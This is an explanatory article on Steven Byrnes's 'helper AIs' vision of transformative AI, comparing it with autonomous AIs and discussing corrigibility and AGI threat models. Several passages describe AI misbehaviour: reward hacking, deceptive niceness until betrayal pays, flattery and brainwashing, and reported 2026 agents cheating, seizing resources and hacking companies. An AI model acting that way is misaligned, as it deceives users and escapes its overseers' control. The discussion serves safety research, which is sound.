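# Steven Byrnes's "Helper AIs" Vision of Transformative AI Success

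## What is the helper-AI vision, and who was working towards it?

"Helper AIs" is Steven Byrnes's name for one future that AI safety researchers hope to bring about, in which very powerful AIs do specifically what humans want. People choose the goals and keep authority, while the AIs work out what those people mean and do it. In 2024, Byrnes thought most of the field was working towards some version of this vision, though he did not accept it himself.

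Byrnes is a physicist by training and a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit that supports science and AI research. He works there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that can learn and do the full range of things humans can, but Byrnes uses it only for systems that could run the world by themselves.

His scheme comes from *Four visions of Transformative AI success* (2024), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Byrnes wanted to know what future people have in mind when they try to make transformative AI (TAI) go well. The usual yardstick for "transformative" is the industrial revolution: among the definitions gathered in *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk*, the research group Epoch's is AI that would, if people deployed it widely, bring a change comparable to that one. Byrnes found four answers to his question:

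- Helper AIs: AIs do specifically what humans want them to do.
- Autonomous AIs: AIs act in the world on their own judgement of what is best.
- Enhanced human brains: people make biological brains much more capable, through genetics, drugs or links to computers.
- No TAI: people refrain from building it, for now or for good.

Byrnes warned at the outset that the document was full of oversimplifications and caricatures. He told one commenter that he was asking what he should be working on, or what somebody should be funding, and why. He used the sorting to argue that researchers should put more direct effort into preparing for autonomous AIs, whether or not they liked the idea.

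### What a helper AI is supposed to do

A helper AI is meant to do whatever its human supervisor has in mind. It learns the context and unspoken assumptions from data about people in general, and the details from conversation with the supervisor. Byrnes did not think such an AI would be easy to build, but he argued that people aiming for one at least know what they are hoping for.

Suppose the owner of a café asks a helper AI to cut the electricity bill. The AI knows enough about cafés to leave the fridges on without being told. It cannot know whether the owner would pay for a new oven now to save money over five years, so it asks. Even if it concludes that the owner would be happier selling the café, it does not start looking for buyers.

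By early 2026, programmers were using something like these helper AIs. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Liron, the podcast host and a software engineer, described giving Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code a couple of lines of instruction about a program Liron had written a year before. In about thirty seconds, the agent worked out the thinking behind the code, faster than Liron could reread it. Liron was equally struck that such agents work for a while, then stop and wait for the next command, and counted this as a small reason for optimism. Byrnes answered that the more powerful AIs he worries about will probably have a quite different disposition, because they will come from a different kind of technology.

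### The assumptions behind it

That exchange depends on the first assumption Byrnes attributed to the helper-AI camp, that TAI will look, act and be trained much like today's large language models (LLMs), only better. Developers train an LLM, such as Claude or GPT, first to predict text and then to be useful. A system trained on an enormous quantity of human writing already has most of the background it needs to guess what the café owner left unsaid. And if TAI is a better LLM, what researchers learn about keeping today's models obedient has a fair chance of applying to it.

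Byrnes instead expects what he calls brain-like AGI. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he wrote that human intelligence rests on one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, that this algorithm is more powerful than LLMs, and that somebody will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent it. Nobody knows how to build brain-like AGI yet, so his view is a forecast, as is the camp's assumption.

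The second assumption is "slow takeoff", the field's term for gradual progress. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* gives the definition due to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, under which economic output doubles over four years before there is any single year in which it doubles. Even this "slow" takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever sustained. (Larsen criticizes the definition and wants people to rely less on the whole idea of takeoff speeds.) Gradual progress matters to the helper-AI vision because it gives developers practice. Faults in obedience show up first in models too weak to do much damage, and developers can correct them and then use the corrected models to work on the problems of their successors. If capability arrived in one jump, the first serious test of obedience would come when failure would already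 be disastrous.

Under the remaining two assumptions, powerful AI will need very large amounts of computing, so relatively few organisations will train and run it, while many more will use it through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's machines. There might then be millions of helpers but only a handful of places where anyone has to check on them. The developer can monitor customers' requests, refuse some of them, retrain the model or switch it off. A government that wants to supervise the industry knows which organisations to approach.

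Much of that would no longer hold if TAI needed little computing, and Byrnes disagrees with the camp here too. He thinks it is probably possible, in theory, to run a human-level AI on one consumer graphics card, if somebody knew the right algorithm. Running a model takes much less computing than training it, so this does not refute the camp's assumption outright. But that assumption depends heavily on the first one, that TAI will be a scaled-up LLM. Heavy computing and a small number of builders follow more or less naturally from that, but there is no particular reason to expect either if a new algorithm overtakes LLMs.

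### A permanent arrangement or a stepping stone

People who favour helper AIs hold two views about where they lead. The less common view is that helper AIs are the long-term future, with each generation of humans deciding what it wants and AIs providing it.

Byrnes found that people far more often treat helpers as a safe stepping stone to autonomous AIs or to somewhere else. Future people would use their helpers to solve the technical problems of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend), set up better governance and institutions, and plan what comes next. The attraction is that nobody today has to say what a fully autonomous AI ought to value, because that question is left to people who will have more time and much better research assistants. Byrnes called this passing the buck, and named Christiano and OpenAI among its advocates. He didn't object to trying it as long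 as somebody also worked on the problem directly, since people with helpers might be only slightly more competent than people today and would have less time.

Other writers have spelled out the steps. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* sketches a scenario in which the first people to control a superhuman AGI that follows their intentions realize how dangerous the situation is. They declare a worldwide moratorium on developing more AGI, promise to share the benefits so that other governments will agree, and use their own AGI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. They then have it work on "value alignment", the problem of giving an AI good values of its own, and finally launch an AI that no longer takes orders. Every step before the last requires an obedient AI and people who give it orders wisely and quickly, as the writer hopes they will.

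A more modest version appears in *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024). Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it, and the post largely restates work by the researcher Max Harms, who wants it to be the only thing an AI cares about. The post presents corrigibility as a way to gain time while the risk from AI is acute, and leaves open whether it makes sense as a long-term strategy. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposed one of the purest forms of helper AI, a model whose overriding objective is to empower particular humans to guide, correct and control it.

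Byrnes mentioned another use for a helper, which he put under the vision of not building TAI. Somebody could build a safe and powerful AI, roughly like a helper, and use it to stop everyone else's research. Researchers call this a "pivotal act", and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, has sometimes advocated it. Byrnes was not sure how it would work in detail or whether anyone was attempting it, but he supposed the immediate technical work would look much like work on helper AIs.

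Helper AIs would have to keep working through every later invention and generation of supervisors if they were a permanent arrangement, but only until people found something better if they were a stepping stone. Nobody can say in advance how long that would take.

### Who was in the camp in 2024

Byrnes said helper AIs were by and large the main vision of people at the companies building LLMs, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a smaller London company that began with a focus on safety. He also included Christiano, Open Philanthropy (a grant-maker) and, he thought, most safety researchers who work with machine learning. He was not part of this group and had not surveyed anyone, so the classification reflects only his own view at the time.

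He also claimed that most current technical research belongs to this vision. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest example. People compare a model's answers, developers turn the comparisons into a score, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score well. Success means that a human approves, which is close to the definition of a helper. Scalable oversight extends the idea to work that a person could not check alone. For example, one AI writes a long program, a second AI looks for faults in it, and a human judges the faults it reports. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, might let a supervisor check whether the AI is pursuing the request or only appears to be.

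Byrnes also put most research on value learning on the list, because narrow value learning is enough for a helper and he judged that few people were attempting more. Narrow value learning means learning what a person wants in the task at hand, as with the café owner and the oven. Ambitious value learning means learning human values well enough to act on them in situations that no human has foreseen.

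On the governance side, Byrnes listed model evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities, and responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits in advance to stronger safeguards once its models reach certain levels of ability. He also listed liability and antitrust law as incentives for safety, and treaties that would require government approval for sufficiently large training runs. The treaties make sense only if powerful AI needs a great deal of computing, a forecast that the camp's technical work also relies on. Another strand of work considers how AIs might serve what humans want collectively, not just what one supervisor wants. This requires a procedure for combining millions of conflicting wishes, and Byrnes pointed to experiments with "democratic inputs to AI" as work on that.

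Some independent evidence supports Byrnes's list of research, but not his account of the motives behind it. The safety researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published a few months after his post, were most excited about interpretability, evaluations and governance, all of which he had included. However, the interviewer chose people partly by who was easy to track down, and found nobody available from MIRI, whose staff are among the most likely to reject the helper-AI vision. A person can also be keen on interpretability without wanting helper AIs, because it would be useful for inspecting almost any AI.

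One commenter on Byrnes's post thought its description of the camp would mislead readers, particularly about Christiano. The commenter said Christiano gave less than a 50% chance to TAI looking like LLMs, if that means getting most of its abilities from the kind of text-prediction training in use at the time. So the most prominent individual on the list did not hold the camp's first assumption, or at least did not rely on it. Byrnes thanked the commenter and replied that the visions were caricatures that differed in several ways at once. The correction matters for judging the vision because an argument that LLMs will be overtaken does not automatically count against everyone who hopes for helper AIs.

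### Wei Dai's earlier list

In "AI Safety Success Stories" (2019), Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, sorted researchers by the future they hoped for, as Byrnes later did. Wei Dai's reason was that people who all say they want "safe" AI often mean different things by it. Wei Dai described five stories and rated each on several scales, including "reliance on human safety", which is roughly how far a good outcome depends on the judgement of the people in charge. The last column below matches the stories to Byrnes's scheme.

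| Wei Dai's story | What the AI does | Autonomy | Reliance on human safety | Nearest match in Byrnes's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | Takes over the world and runs it according to human values | High | Low | Autonomous AI |
| Pivotal Tool | Performs one limited but decisive act, then waits for instructions | Low | High | Helper used for a pivotal act |
| Corrigible Contender | Acts on the short-term preferences of its users and competes with other AGIs | Medium | High | Helper AI |
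| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Cures diseases and solves other problems while world powers hold back stronger AI | Low | Medium | Helper as stepping stone |
| Research Assistant | Helps a leading project to extend its lead and do further research | Low | Medium | Helper as stepping stone |

Four of the five are helpers of some kind, so Byrnes's first vision covers plans that need quite different conditions. The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver needs strong global coordination. The Pivotal Tool needs no coordination, but its owners must be far ahead of everyone else. The Corrigible Contender, which is closest to the helper AI as Byrnes defines it, needs neither coordination nor a lead. It is the only one of the five for which Wei Dai allowed no loss of capability for the sake of safety, because it has to compete with rival AGIs, including any that no one controls.

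## How does a helper AI differ from an autonomous AI or an enhanced human brain?

Autonomous AIs act on their own judgement of what is best. People who expect them usually imagine something more like a human or an animal than a chatbot. Such an AI makes its own plans, finds ways round obstacles and keeps learning on the job without new training data from people. In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, Byrnes distinguished autonomous AIs from helpers more by what each is supposed to be trying to do than by how much freedom it has.

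The café owner's helper can infer what the owner had in mind, or ask. For an autonomous AI, "do what the human wants" will often give no guidance. There may be nobody to ask or no time to ask, and the decision may depend on knowledge that no human has. People might even be unsure or mistaken about what they would want if they understood the whole situation.

Byrnes expects this to happen often, because AIs that invent new science and technology will keep creating situations unlike anything in human experience. Suppose an AI discovers a cheap way to make conscious software. An autonomous AI might have to decide how many of these minds there should be and what anyone owes them, without any settled human answer to guide it.

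### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Paul Christiano described the two learning problems in his essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An AI that does narrow value learning might learn that someone wants an appointment on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone, or that a programmer wants to fix one bug without introducing others. It may correct what the person would recognise as errors, but it does not replace their short-term goals with very different ones. At the ambitious extreme, an AI could keep pursuing a person's goals after that person died. If humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted.

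Ambitious value learning is hard partly because people give conflicting answers even to familiar questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. Christiano doubted that there is always one thing a person "really" wants. The AI would also have to extend people's answers to technologies nobody has thought of, and Christiano could not see how to solve this even with unlimited computing power. In narrow value learning, where someone's preferences are vague or contradictory, the AI only has to do as well as a human would and make improvements that people would reliably count as improvements.

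A helper AI needs only narrow value learning because it can keep asking people as circumstances change, whereas an autonomous AI needs ambitious value learning because it will act where nobody can answer. One commenter on Byrnes's post thought the two differed little, since people could easily turn a helper into an autonomous AI. Byrnes agreed that they could turn it into a dangerous one, but said they would still have to solve ambitious value learning to make one that anybody would want around.

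It is less clear that narrow value learning is enough for a very powerful helper. Such a helper could make far better long-term plans than humans can, and knowing about someone's appointment on Tuesday would not help it choose among its plans. Christiano answered that people also have intermediate goals, such as staying in control of their AIs, gaining resources and learning more about what they want. An AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals without settling any deep question of value. It could also catch mistakes in a person's reasoning as they thought through a hard question.

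I think that hope is reasonable, but it depends on the AI learning what "staying in control" means well enough to apply the idea correctly in unfamiliar conditions. Christiano admitted that nobody yet understood very well how narrow value learning relates to controlling superintelligent systems.

### Freedom to act and freedom to judge

Helpers may work with a lot of freedom. The commenter who objected to Byrnes's description of Christiano also pointed out that one copy of a helper might do the equivalent of many months of research without any contact with a human. To speed up research thirtyfold, AI has to do at least 97% of the work, because humans working at their old speed would have time for only about a thirtieth of it. The commenter still considered such a system a helper because its developer could switch it off, monitor everything going in and out, and retrain it.

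Byrnes replied that they were emphasising different things, and gave two examples. In one, an AI invents a better solar cell by doing what a human research team would do. On its own, it may rent a laboratory, apply for permits, order parts and run experiments with robots. Byrnes put this AI close to the helper end, despite its enormous freedom to act, because its makers wanted a better solar cell and will be able to recognise one.

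In the other example, religious fundamentalists build an AI that only thinks and chats with them. It cannot physically control its off switch, but it notices an error in their beliefs and talks them out of their faith. Byrnes put this AI much closer to the autonomous end because its makers never asked for this and had no interest in questioning their religion. The AI had to decide for itself what they ought to believe and act on that instead of their wishes.

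Developers could make training by human approval more careful by letting people reflect at length before they approve or reject an answer, with a weaker AI to help them brainstorm. Byrnes thought this would be only a small step from narrow towards ambitious value learning. For example, a religious believer who does not want to question his faith could still avoid questioning it, even with the extra time.

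This also matters in politics and ethics, where people often want things they might not want after reflection, and where the result of that reflection may depend on how somebody frames the choice. Byrnes doubted that an AI could learn to handle such questions well from the approval of ordinary people, and thought it would have to do the reflecting itself. Adding up many people's wishes does not solve this problem, because methods for doing so usually take the wishes as given. A helper is also not much use to someone who never asks its opinion, or who replaces it with a more flattering model when it gives one.

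The example is less reassuring if the AI is the one that's mistaken. An AI willing to argue its makers out of a false belief might also argue them out of a true one, and they would have no obvious way to tell the difference. Good judgement therefore matters much more in an autonomous AI than in a helper AI.

Byrnes did not think there was a sharp line between the two kinds of AI. He described a continuum:

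- A sycophantic "servant" AI does whatever gets immediate approval.
- A "parent" AI cares a lot about the human's opinion, but will overrule it for what it sees as the human's long-term good.
- An "independent" AI could operate perfectly well without ever having met a human.

The helper people hope for is close to a servant, but not quite one. A café owner who wants lower bills gains nothing from an AI that praises all of the owner's ideas. But if the AI secretly began negotiating the sale of the café because the owner would be happier without the business, it would be acting like a parent.

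### What speaks for helpers

Byrnes's post lists causes for concern under each vision but doesn't list advantages. Its contrasts between helpers and autonomous AIs imply several, though some look weaker given his later writing.

The most obvious difference is that people can say what a helper AI is meant to achieve. If a café owner asks it to lower the energy bill, it has worked if the bill goes down and the owner is happy with how that happened. Nobody has a comparable test for an AI that is supposed to do what is best. But Byrnes argued in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026) that the helper's target is less clear than it looks. A person's goals are partly undecided and other people can change them, and it is very hard to find a principled difference between informing someone and manipulating them. A helper may change what the owner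 wants by showing them five years of energy costs, or by showing them only the figures that favour a new oven, and in both cases it ends up doing what the owner wants.

The learning problem is also easier, since narrow value learning is enough, though it isn't necessarily easy. Christiano's research programme rested partly on the idea that people could build AIs that do only what their supervisors would want them to do. Byrnes remarked in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (March 2026) that this sounds much simpler than it is.

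Helpers would also leave people with a say in the future. Byrnes is fairly confident that within years of autonomous AIs reaching roughly human level, biological humans will lose all influence over the future, except where the AIs choose to consult or protect them. He thinks this would be procedurally wrong, whatever the outcome, because most people alive presumably don't want it. With helpers, people could at least change their minds, as long as they kept supervising the AIs.

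Finally, helpers don't need good values of their own. With autonomous AIs, a good outcome depends entirely on the AIs having good values and keeping them as they reflect, modify themselves and design their successors. Byrnes called this a single point of failure. If a helper has a mistaken idea of what is good, its supervisor can correct it.

This last advantage applies only to mistakes about what is good, not to a failure of the AI's willingness to help. If a very powerful AI stopped being willing to help, nobody could correct anything. Byrnes made a similar point in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), where the pessimist in an imaginary debate replies that getting an obedient AI wrong would be fatal too.

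### Why Byrnes works on autonomous AIs anyway

Byrnes has mixed feelings about autonomous AIs. He really doesn't like the idea of creating a new intelligent species when most people don't want one. He also expects that humans could no longer contribute anything to the economy and would depend on the AIs' compassion, much as infants, retirees and pets depend on people's. He is less worried than some writers that life would lose its purpose, since retired people are generally happy and many other people enjoy crosswords and mountain climbing.

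Byrnes strongly expects powerful AIs to be conscious, whether or not anyone wants them to be. That would be good if their lives went well, but the ability to run huge numbers of conscious minds on computers would also make suffering possible on a huge scale. This concern partly applies to helper AIs too.

Byrnes works on autonomous AIs because he thinks they are probably coming, perhaps with only years of warning. Preparing for them is different from trying to bring them about, and he wants somebody to be prepared in case people with AI helpers do not appear in time. He also thinks good autonomous AIs would be better placed than helpers to stop ruthless ones.

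One way to give an autonomous AI good goals is to solve ambitious value learning, but Byrnes prefers to start from neuroscience. If humans can make decisions that lead to a good future, then in principle an accurate computer copy of an unusually decent person's brain, called a whole brain emulation, can too. Byrnes thinks emulations are unlikely to arrive before AGI, so he studies how human brains produce compassion and friendship, hoping that programmers could build something similar into brain-like AGI.

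He admits that he couldn't predict in detail what such an AI would want. He would be inclined to trust it anyway, as he trusts the next generation of humans without knowing what they will do with the world. People who want helper AIs hope to have a more definite idea of what their AIs will want.

By July 2026 he had a different favourite. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* assumes that somebody has already built brain-like AGI and that other groups are a year or two behind at most, and perhaps only months. Byrnes then compared several things the AGI might want:

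| What the AGI wants | What Byrnes saw in it | What worried him |
|---|---|---|
| To work out the truth about the dangers of superintelligence and tell people their options | People would probably accept it, and it leaves the decisions to them | People might ignore its advice |
| To work out the same truth and then solve the problem by itself | It could probably stop ruthless AIs for good | It would escape human control, and its idea of goodness would shape the whole future |
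| To be a helpful assistant in whatever people are already doing | Some of the people it helped might be trying to protect the world | It might flatter people or brainwash them, and most people would ask for help with something else |

Byrnes tentatively preferred the truth-telling adviser, though he said he hated the plan and expected it to fail. He thought the helpful assistant was strictly worse than the adviser and harder to build. An AGI that wants immediate approval will flatter people, and one that wants eventual approval has a reason to brainwash them. Even an AGI that is proud of being helpful in the ordinary sense might be too polite to keep pressing someone who is badly wrong.

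The adviser resembles the AI in the story of the fundamentalists. It only talks, as a helper might, but it follows its own judgement about what people need to hear. This ranking is about brain-like AGI, so it is weak evidence about whether an LLM would make a good helper.

### Enhanced brains, or no TAI at all

An enhanced human brain still consists of biological neurons. People might improve it through embryo selection, gene therapy in adults, drugs, or links to computers, such as the implants Neuralink is developing. One commenter wanted to include whole brain emulations in this category, because you could trust an accurate copy of a person about as much as you trust the person. Byrnes counted them as autonomous AIs. An emulation could run a hundred times faster than a brain, and its owners could copy and alter it, none of which is really possible with living tissue.

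Unlike either kind of AI, enhancement doesn't require anyone to work out how to put human values into a human, though some humans have terrible values and enhancement wouldn't fix that. Enhanced brains, like helpers, could be only a stepping stone, with smarter people solving alignment or finding some other way forward. MIRI has expressed enthusiasm for this approach. Byrnes had no objection, but he worried that these people might come too late or be only modestly more capable than people are now. An embryo that parents select today will not be doing research for another twenty years or so.

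In the more ambitious version, enhanced humans become the future superintelligences, perhaps by merging with AI. Byrnes thinks they would be outcompeted, because neurons are slow and a brain can hold only so many of them, so computer chips would eventually far outperform even the best brain. Keeping brains ahead would require a way to stop other people from building more capable AIs. He had also never seen a plausible account of what merging would involve. He guessed that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saw helper AIs as a step towards merging.

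The remaining vision is to not build TAI. Byrnes described its supporters as an uneasy coalition of people who want more time and people who don't want that kind of future at all. He favours delay, other things equal, but people will still need a plan for TAI if it arrives in 17 years instead of 11. He thinks a permanent ban would be unwise and unworkable. If a consumer graphics card is enough to run human-level AI, governments would have to halt all progress on algorithms or send police house to house to confiscate the cards. Somebody could instead use a helper-like AI for a pivotal act, but in July 2026 Byrnes still could not think of a self-contained engineering problem whose solution would make one possible. He considered having the AI develop whole brain emulation, but concluded that it would probably have to invent, within a couple of years at best, injectable nanobots that could scan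 trillions of connections inside a living brain.

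## Would helper AIs keep people safe until something better is found?

Byrnes's main reason for rejecting the helper-AI vision would apply even if every helper obeyed perfectly. He expects somebody, by accident or on purpose, to build a ruthless AGI, meaning an autonomous one that seeks power and doesn't care whether people live or die. People with helpers would have to stop anyone from building one, presumably through governance, or defend themselves against it. A café owner with an obedient helper is no safer than anyone else if another person's AI releases a deadly virus.

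Byrnes is strongly pessimistic about both prevention and defence. In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, he added that he was no expert and that reasonable people could disagree. He thought people in the field disagreed about this question more than about most others, and he had seen little work on it.

### Why people with helpers might lose

Byrnes (2022) had already argued for this pessimism in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, claiming that in many scenarios where a bad AGI escapes human control, powerful, good AGIs that already exist would fail to protect people.

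One reason helper AIs might not keep people safe is that attack may be easier than defence. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a "many-to-one" problem, because defenders have to secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one success. The balance probably varies from field to field. A software company with a good AI can find and repair its own flaws before an attacker uses them, but nobody can vaccinate eight billion people quickly.

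The defenders may also restrict their own AGIs. An owner who can't be sure that an AGI is good will probably keep it away from the power grid, forbid it to copy itself and make it wait for approval, while an escaped ruthless AGI has no owner to restrict it. Byrnes also listed limited resources as a disadvantage for the defenders. Most of the world's computers would presumably be busy with ordinary work when the trouble started.

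If defence is this difficult, the good side has to prevent bad AGIs from existing at all. That could mean interfering with people who haven't yet harmed anyone, some of them in other countries, and Byrnes expected responsible people to be reluctant to use their AGIs so aggressively. He doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. The remaining options he saw were extreme:

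- Somebody forcibly prevents the creation of any AGI.
- Friendly AGIs that no longer accept human correction do the defending.
- People build an enormous defence system against all AGIs after one has caused a catastrophe.

Byrnes thought some of these might be technically possible but that people probably wouldn't carry them out.

The option of friendly AGIs that humans can't correct is close to Byrnes's vision of good autonomous AIs. They could invent technology, copy themselves and improve themselves without waiting for humans, so they should be a better match for a ruthless AGI than helper AIs would be. They might also be strong enough to stop anyone from building one.

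Helpers could have part of this advantage too. Byrnes's solar-cell AI rents laboratories and runs experiments on its own, and it still counts as close to a helper. Similarly, a government could authorise a helper in advance to repair software or design vaccines at its own pace. But a helper wouldn't disable a foreign data centre on a suspicion if its supervisors had ruled that out. The difference in defence therefore depends largely on what the people in charge are willing to permit.

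In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes acknowledged that parts of his 2022 post assumed, without saying so, that alignment is hard or that making an AGI safe makes it much less capable. If neither is true, owners can trust their AGIs with more power and keep them safe without losing much capability. Byrnes said he understood the optimists better when he imagined Claude getting steadily smarter, with its oddities fixed, until a user could make it care about their long-term interests just by writing that in its instructions. He doesn't believe this will happen, because he doesn't think TAI will be a smarter Claude.

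### Why Byrnes expects AGI to be ruthless

An AI that can start an innovative company and run it for years isn't choosing its actions at random, so something has to explain how it finds actions that work. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a dialogue with an imaginary optimist, Byrnes argued that only two explanations work in practice. The AI may imitate people who already know what to do. Or it may want certain things to happen and search for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI that is much better than humans at essentially everything.)

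Byrnes thinks today's LLMs rely almost entirely on imitation. They learn to predict human text in a stage called pretraining, and can then produce it themselves. Nice behaviour in the text mostly stays nice when an LLM reproduces it, so Byrnes agrees with most researchers that Claude probably isn't being friendly to hide a plot.

*Foom & Doom 2* illustrates how much pretraining contributes with a partly made-up example of an LLM that has to prove a difficult theorem. The chance of a correct proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human approval, and 30% after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and all the later training multiplies it by 300. But the later training also turns a model that almost never proves the theorem into one that often does, so the example is weak evidence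 about which stage matters more to someone who needs a proof.

Byrnes expects AIs that learn by imitating humans to reach a limit. In the comments on his 2026 post, he imagined sealing millions of LLMs in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and industry without anyone giving them training data. He thinks today's LLMs could not do this. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would pile up. Byrnes argued that only a process that checks ideas against their consequences would work for centuries, and that it would gradually erase whatever the LLMs had learned from human text.

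Brain-like AGI would not imitate people in this way to begin with. It would get its aims from a reward function, the piece of code that scores what happens to it, and would treat people's behaviour as information. In Byrnes's example, someone without social instincts who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but feels no desire to fit in and no concern for Ahmed. A brain-like AGI would see humans the same way unless its programmers found a reward function that made it care about people, and nobody knows how to write one.

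A powerful search for reward also distorts innocent aims. "It's good if the human is happy" turns into making the human's happiness as certain as possible, for example by forcibly drugging them, and "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes points to older reinforcement-learning programs that exploited mistakes in their scoring, such as one that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. These programs show that such systems pursue the score rather than what the programmer meant. They were far too weak to show whether a much more capable system would plot against people, and nobody can test a brain-like AGI before it exists.

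Byrnes also expects very little warning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicted that a much more powerful kind of AI, needing much less computing, would emerge suddenly in one place. He guessed that once brain-like AGI did anything impressive, superintelligence would take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research. Even at the upper end, thirty researchers could do that in a year. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast that assumes progress through LLMs, puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes's reason is that human intelligence seems to rest on a fairly simple algorithm. One critic replied that even a simple algorithm can take a long time to get working. That seems right, because an algorithm that is short to describe may still have taken many failed attempts to develop.

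### What LLM progress in 2026 changes

LLMs kept improving in 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

Some of the ideas may have come from people. According to *anaguma's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent a year on the problem with a colleague, using AI tools including OpenAI's Codex. He was concerned that OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions. OpenAI denied having seen their work.

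Even so, the proof is hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs can't go beyond existing human knowledge. But it doesn't settle what would happen in Byrnes's sealed box, because humans had stated the question precisely and a computer could check the answer. The LLMs in the box would have to choose their own questions for centuries and judge the answers themselves.

The pace of progress also counts against an early plateau. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an anniversary post for the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) wrote that in 2025 AI agents became able to automate software tasks lasting hours. By their account, Anthropic's model Mythos had the hacking ability of a nation state by March 2026.

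Byrnes allowed that he might be wrong about LLMs. If someone does get them far beyond human knowledge, he argued, it will be by giving them the full power of consequentialism, and they will then be ruthless by default too. *Foom & Doom 2* describes how this might happen. Training on human approval removes rude and incoherent behaviour, but it can't separate an AI that is nice from one that is nice only until betrayal benefits it, because the two look the same to the person approving. Training for success by any available means then favours the second kind.

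Events in 2026 partly fit this prediction. Yudkowsky and colleagues described how groups of AI agents at OpenAI coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access, and how some hacked other companies. This is good evidence that capable LLM agents can break rules in pursuit of a goal, but weaker evidence that they are indifferent to human life, since an agent can cheat on a task without any further plan.

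One commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post suggested that LLMs could become more capable without becoming ruthless. The commenter argued that humans are consequentialists and could fill the sealed box with inventions, but their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. LLMs may have picked up something like those instincts from human text, and might keep them while learning to invent. Byrnes answered that an LLM can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but can't imitate Joe's learning process in a way that would carry over to an unfamiliar subject. Whether that stays true depends on how developers give LLMs lasting memory and learning. *My research agenda and work*, another researcher's plan, treats LLMs with such additions as the most likely route to AI capable of taking over, but allows that Byrnes's brain-like AGI could overtake them.

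Byrnes wrote that his conclusion hardly depends on whether superintelligence comes from LLMs or from something new. That may be true of its ruthlessness, but the source matters a great deal for defence. A superintelligent LLM would probably come from one of a few large companies that governments already watch, after weaker models had shown some of the same faults. In that case, the defenders' helper AIs might be only slightly less capable than the AI they had to stop. Defenders would have none of these advantages against a brain-like AGI from a small, unknown team. The progress of 2026 has therefore weakened Byrnes's case that superintelligence would come as a surprise more than his case that it would be ruthless.

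Byrnes still expects brain-like AGI to overtake LLMs. His review of 4 December 2026, the latest edition of *My AGI safety research*, opens with the threat model he has had since 2019, when he was blogging about AGI as a hobby. He copied that section from the previous year's review with minor updates.

### Could AIs with strange motives still be safe?

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned how closely an AI's motives have to match ours. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book that training produces a tangle of alien drives that will be catastrophic in a powerful AI. Carlsmith agreed that alien drives would be a serious problem in an AI that pursued its own long-term goals as hard as it could. But he thinks people should build AIs that follow instructions safely, and that this leaves much more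 room for error.

Such an AI needs a firm disposition to turn down chances to go rogue. Its reasons don't have to be human ones, and it only has to refuse in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one. A café owner's helper might refuse to hack the electricity company because of an aversion that no human shares, and the company would be just as safe. Carlsmith compared this with image-recognition systems, which make mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use on images unlike those in their training.

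Carlsmith acknowledges that his argument leaves some problems open. An AI that won't do one forbidden thing may do something similar that it isn't averse to, so the helper that refuses to hack the company might send the company a misleading letter instead. An AI might also fake good behaviour during training, or get its first truly dangerous opportunity in conditions unlike any it has seen. Carlsmith thinks strange motives make these last two problems harder, because people can't easily predict how an alien aversion will apply to a new case. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, and thinks relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives would be extremely dangerous.

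Byrnes is closer to Carlsmith here than his talk of ruthless sociopaths suggests. He thinks even a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as about results, much as a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend will use all their intelligence to be one. They differ over how reassuring current systems are. Carlsmith thinks that if today's AIs behave fairly well because of a mix of strange drives, more powerful ones might too. Byrnes attributes the good behaviour of LLMs to their imitation of people, which a brain-like AGI would lack. If Byrnes is right, Carlsmith's argument may still show that people can make safe helpers out of LLMs, but those helpers would have to deal with a ruthless AGI of another kind.

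### Leaving the problem to people with helpers

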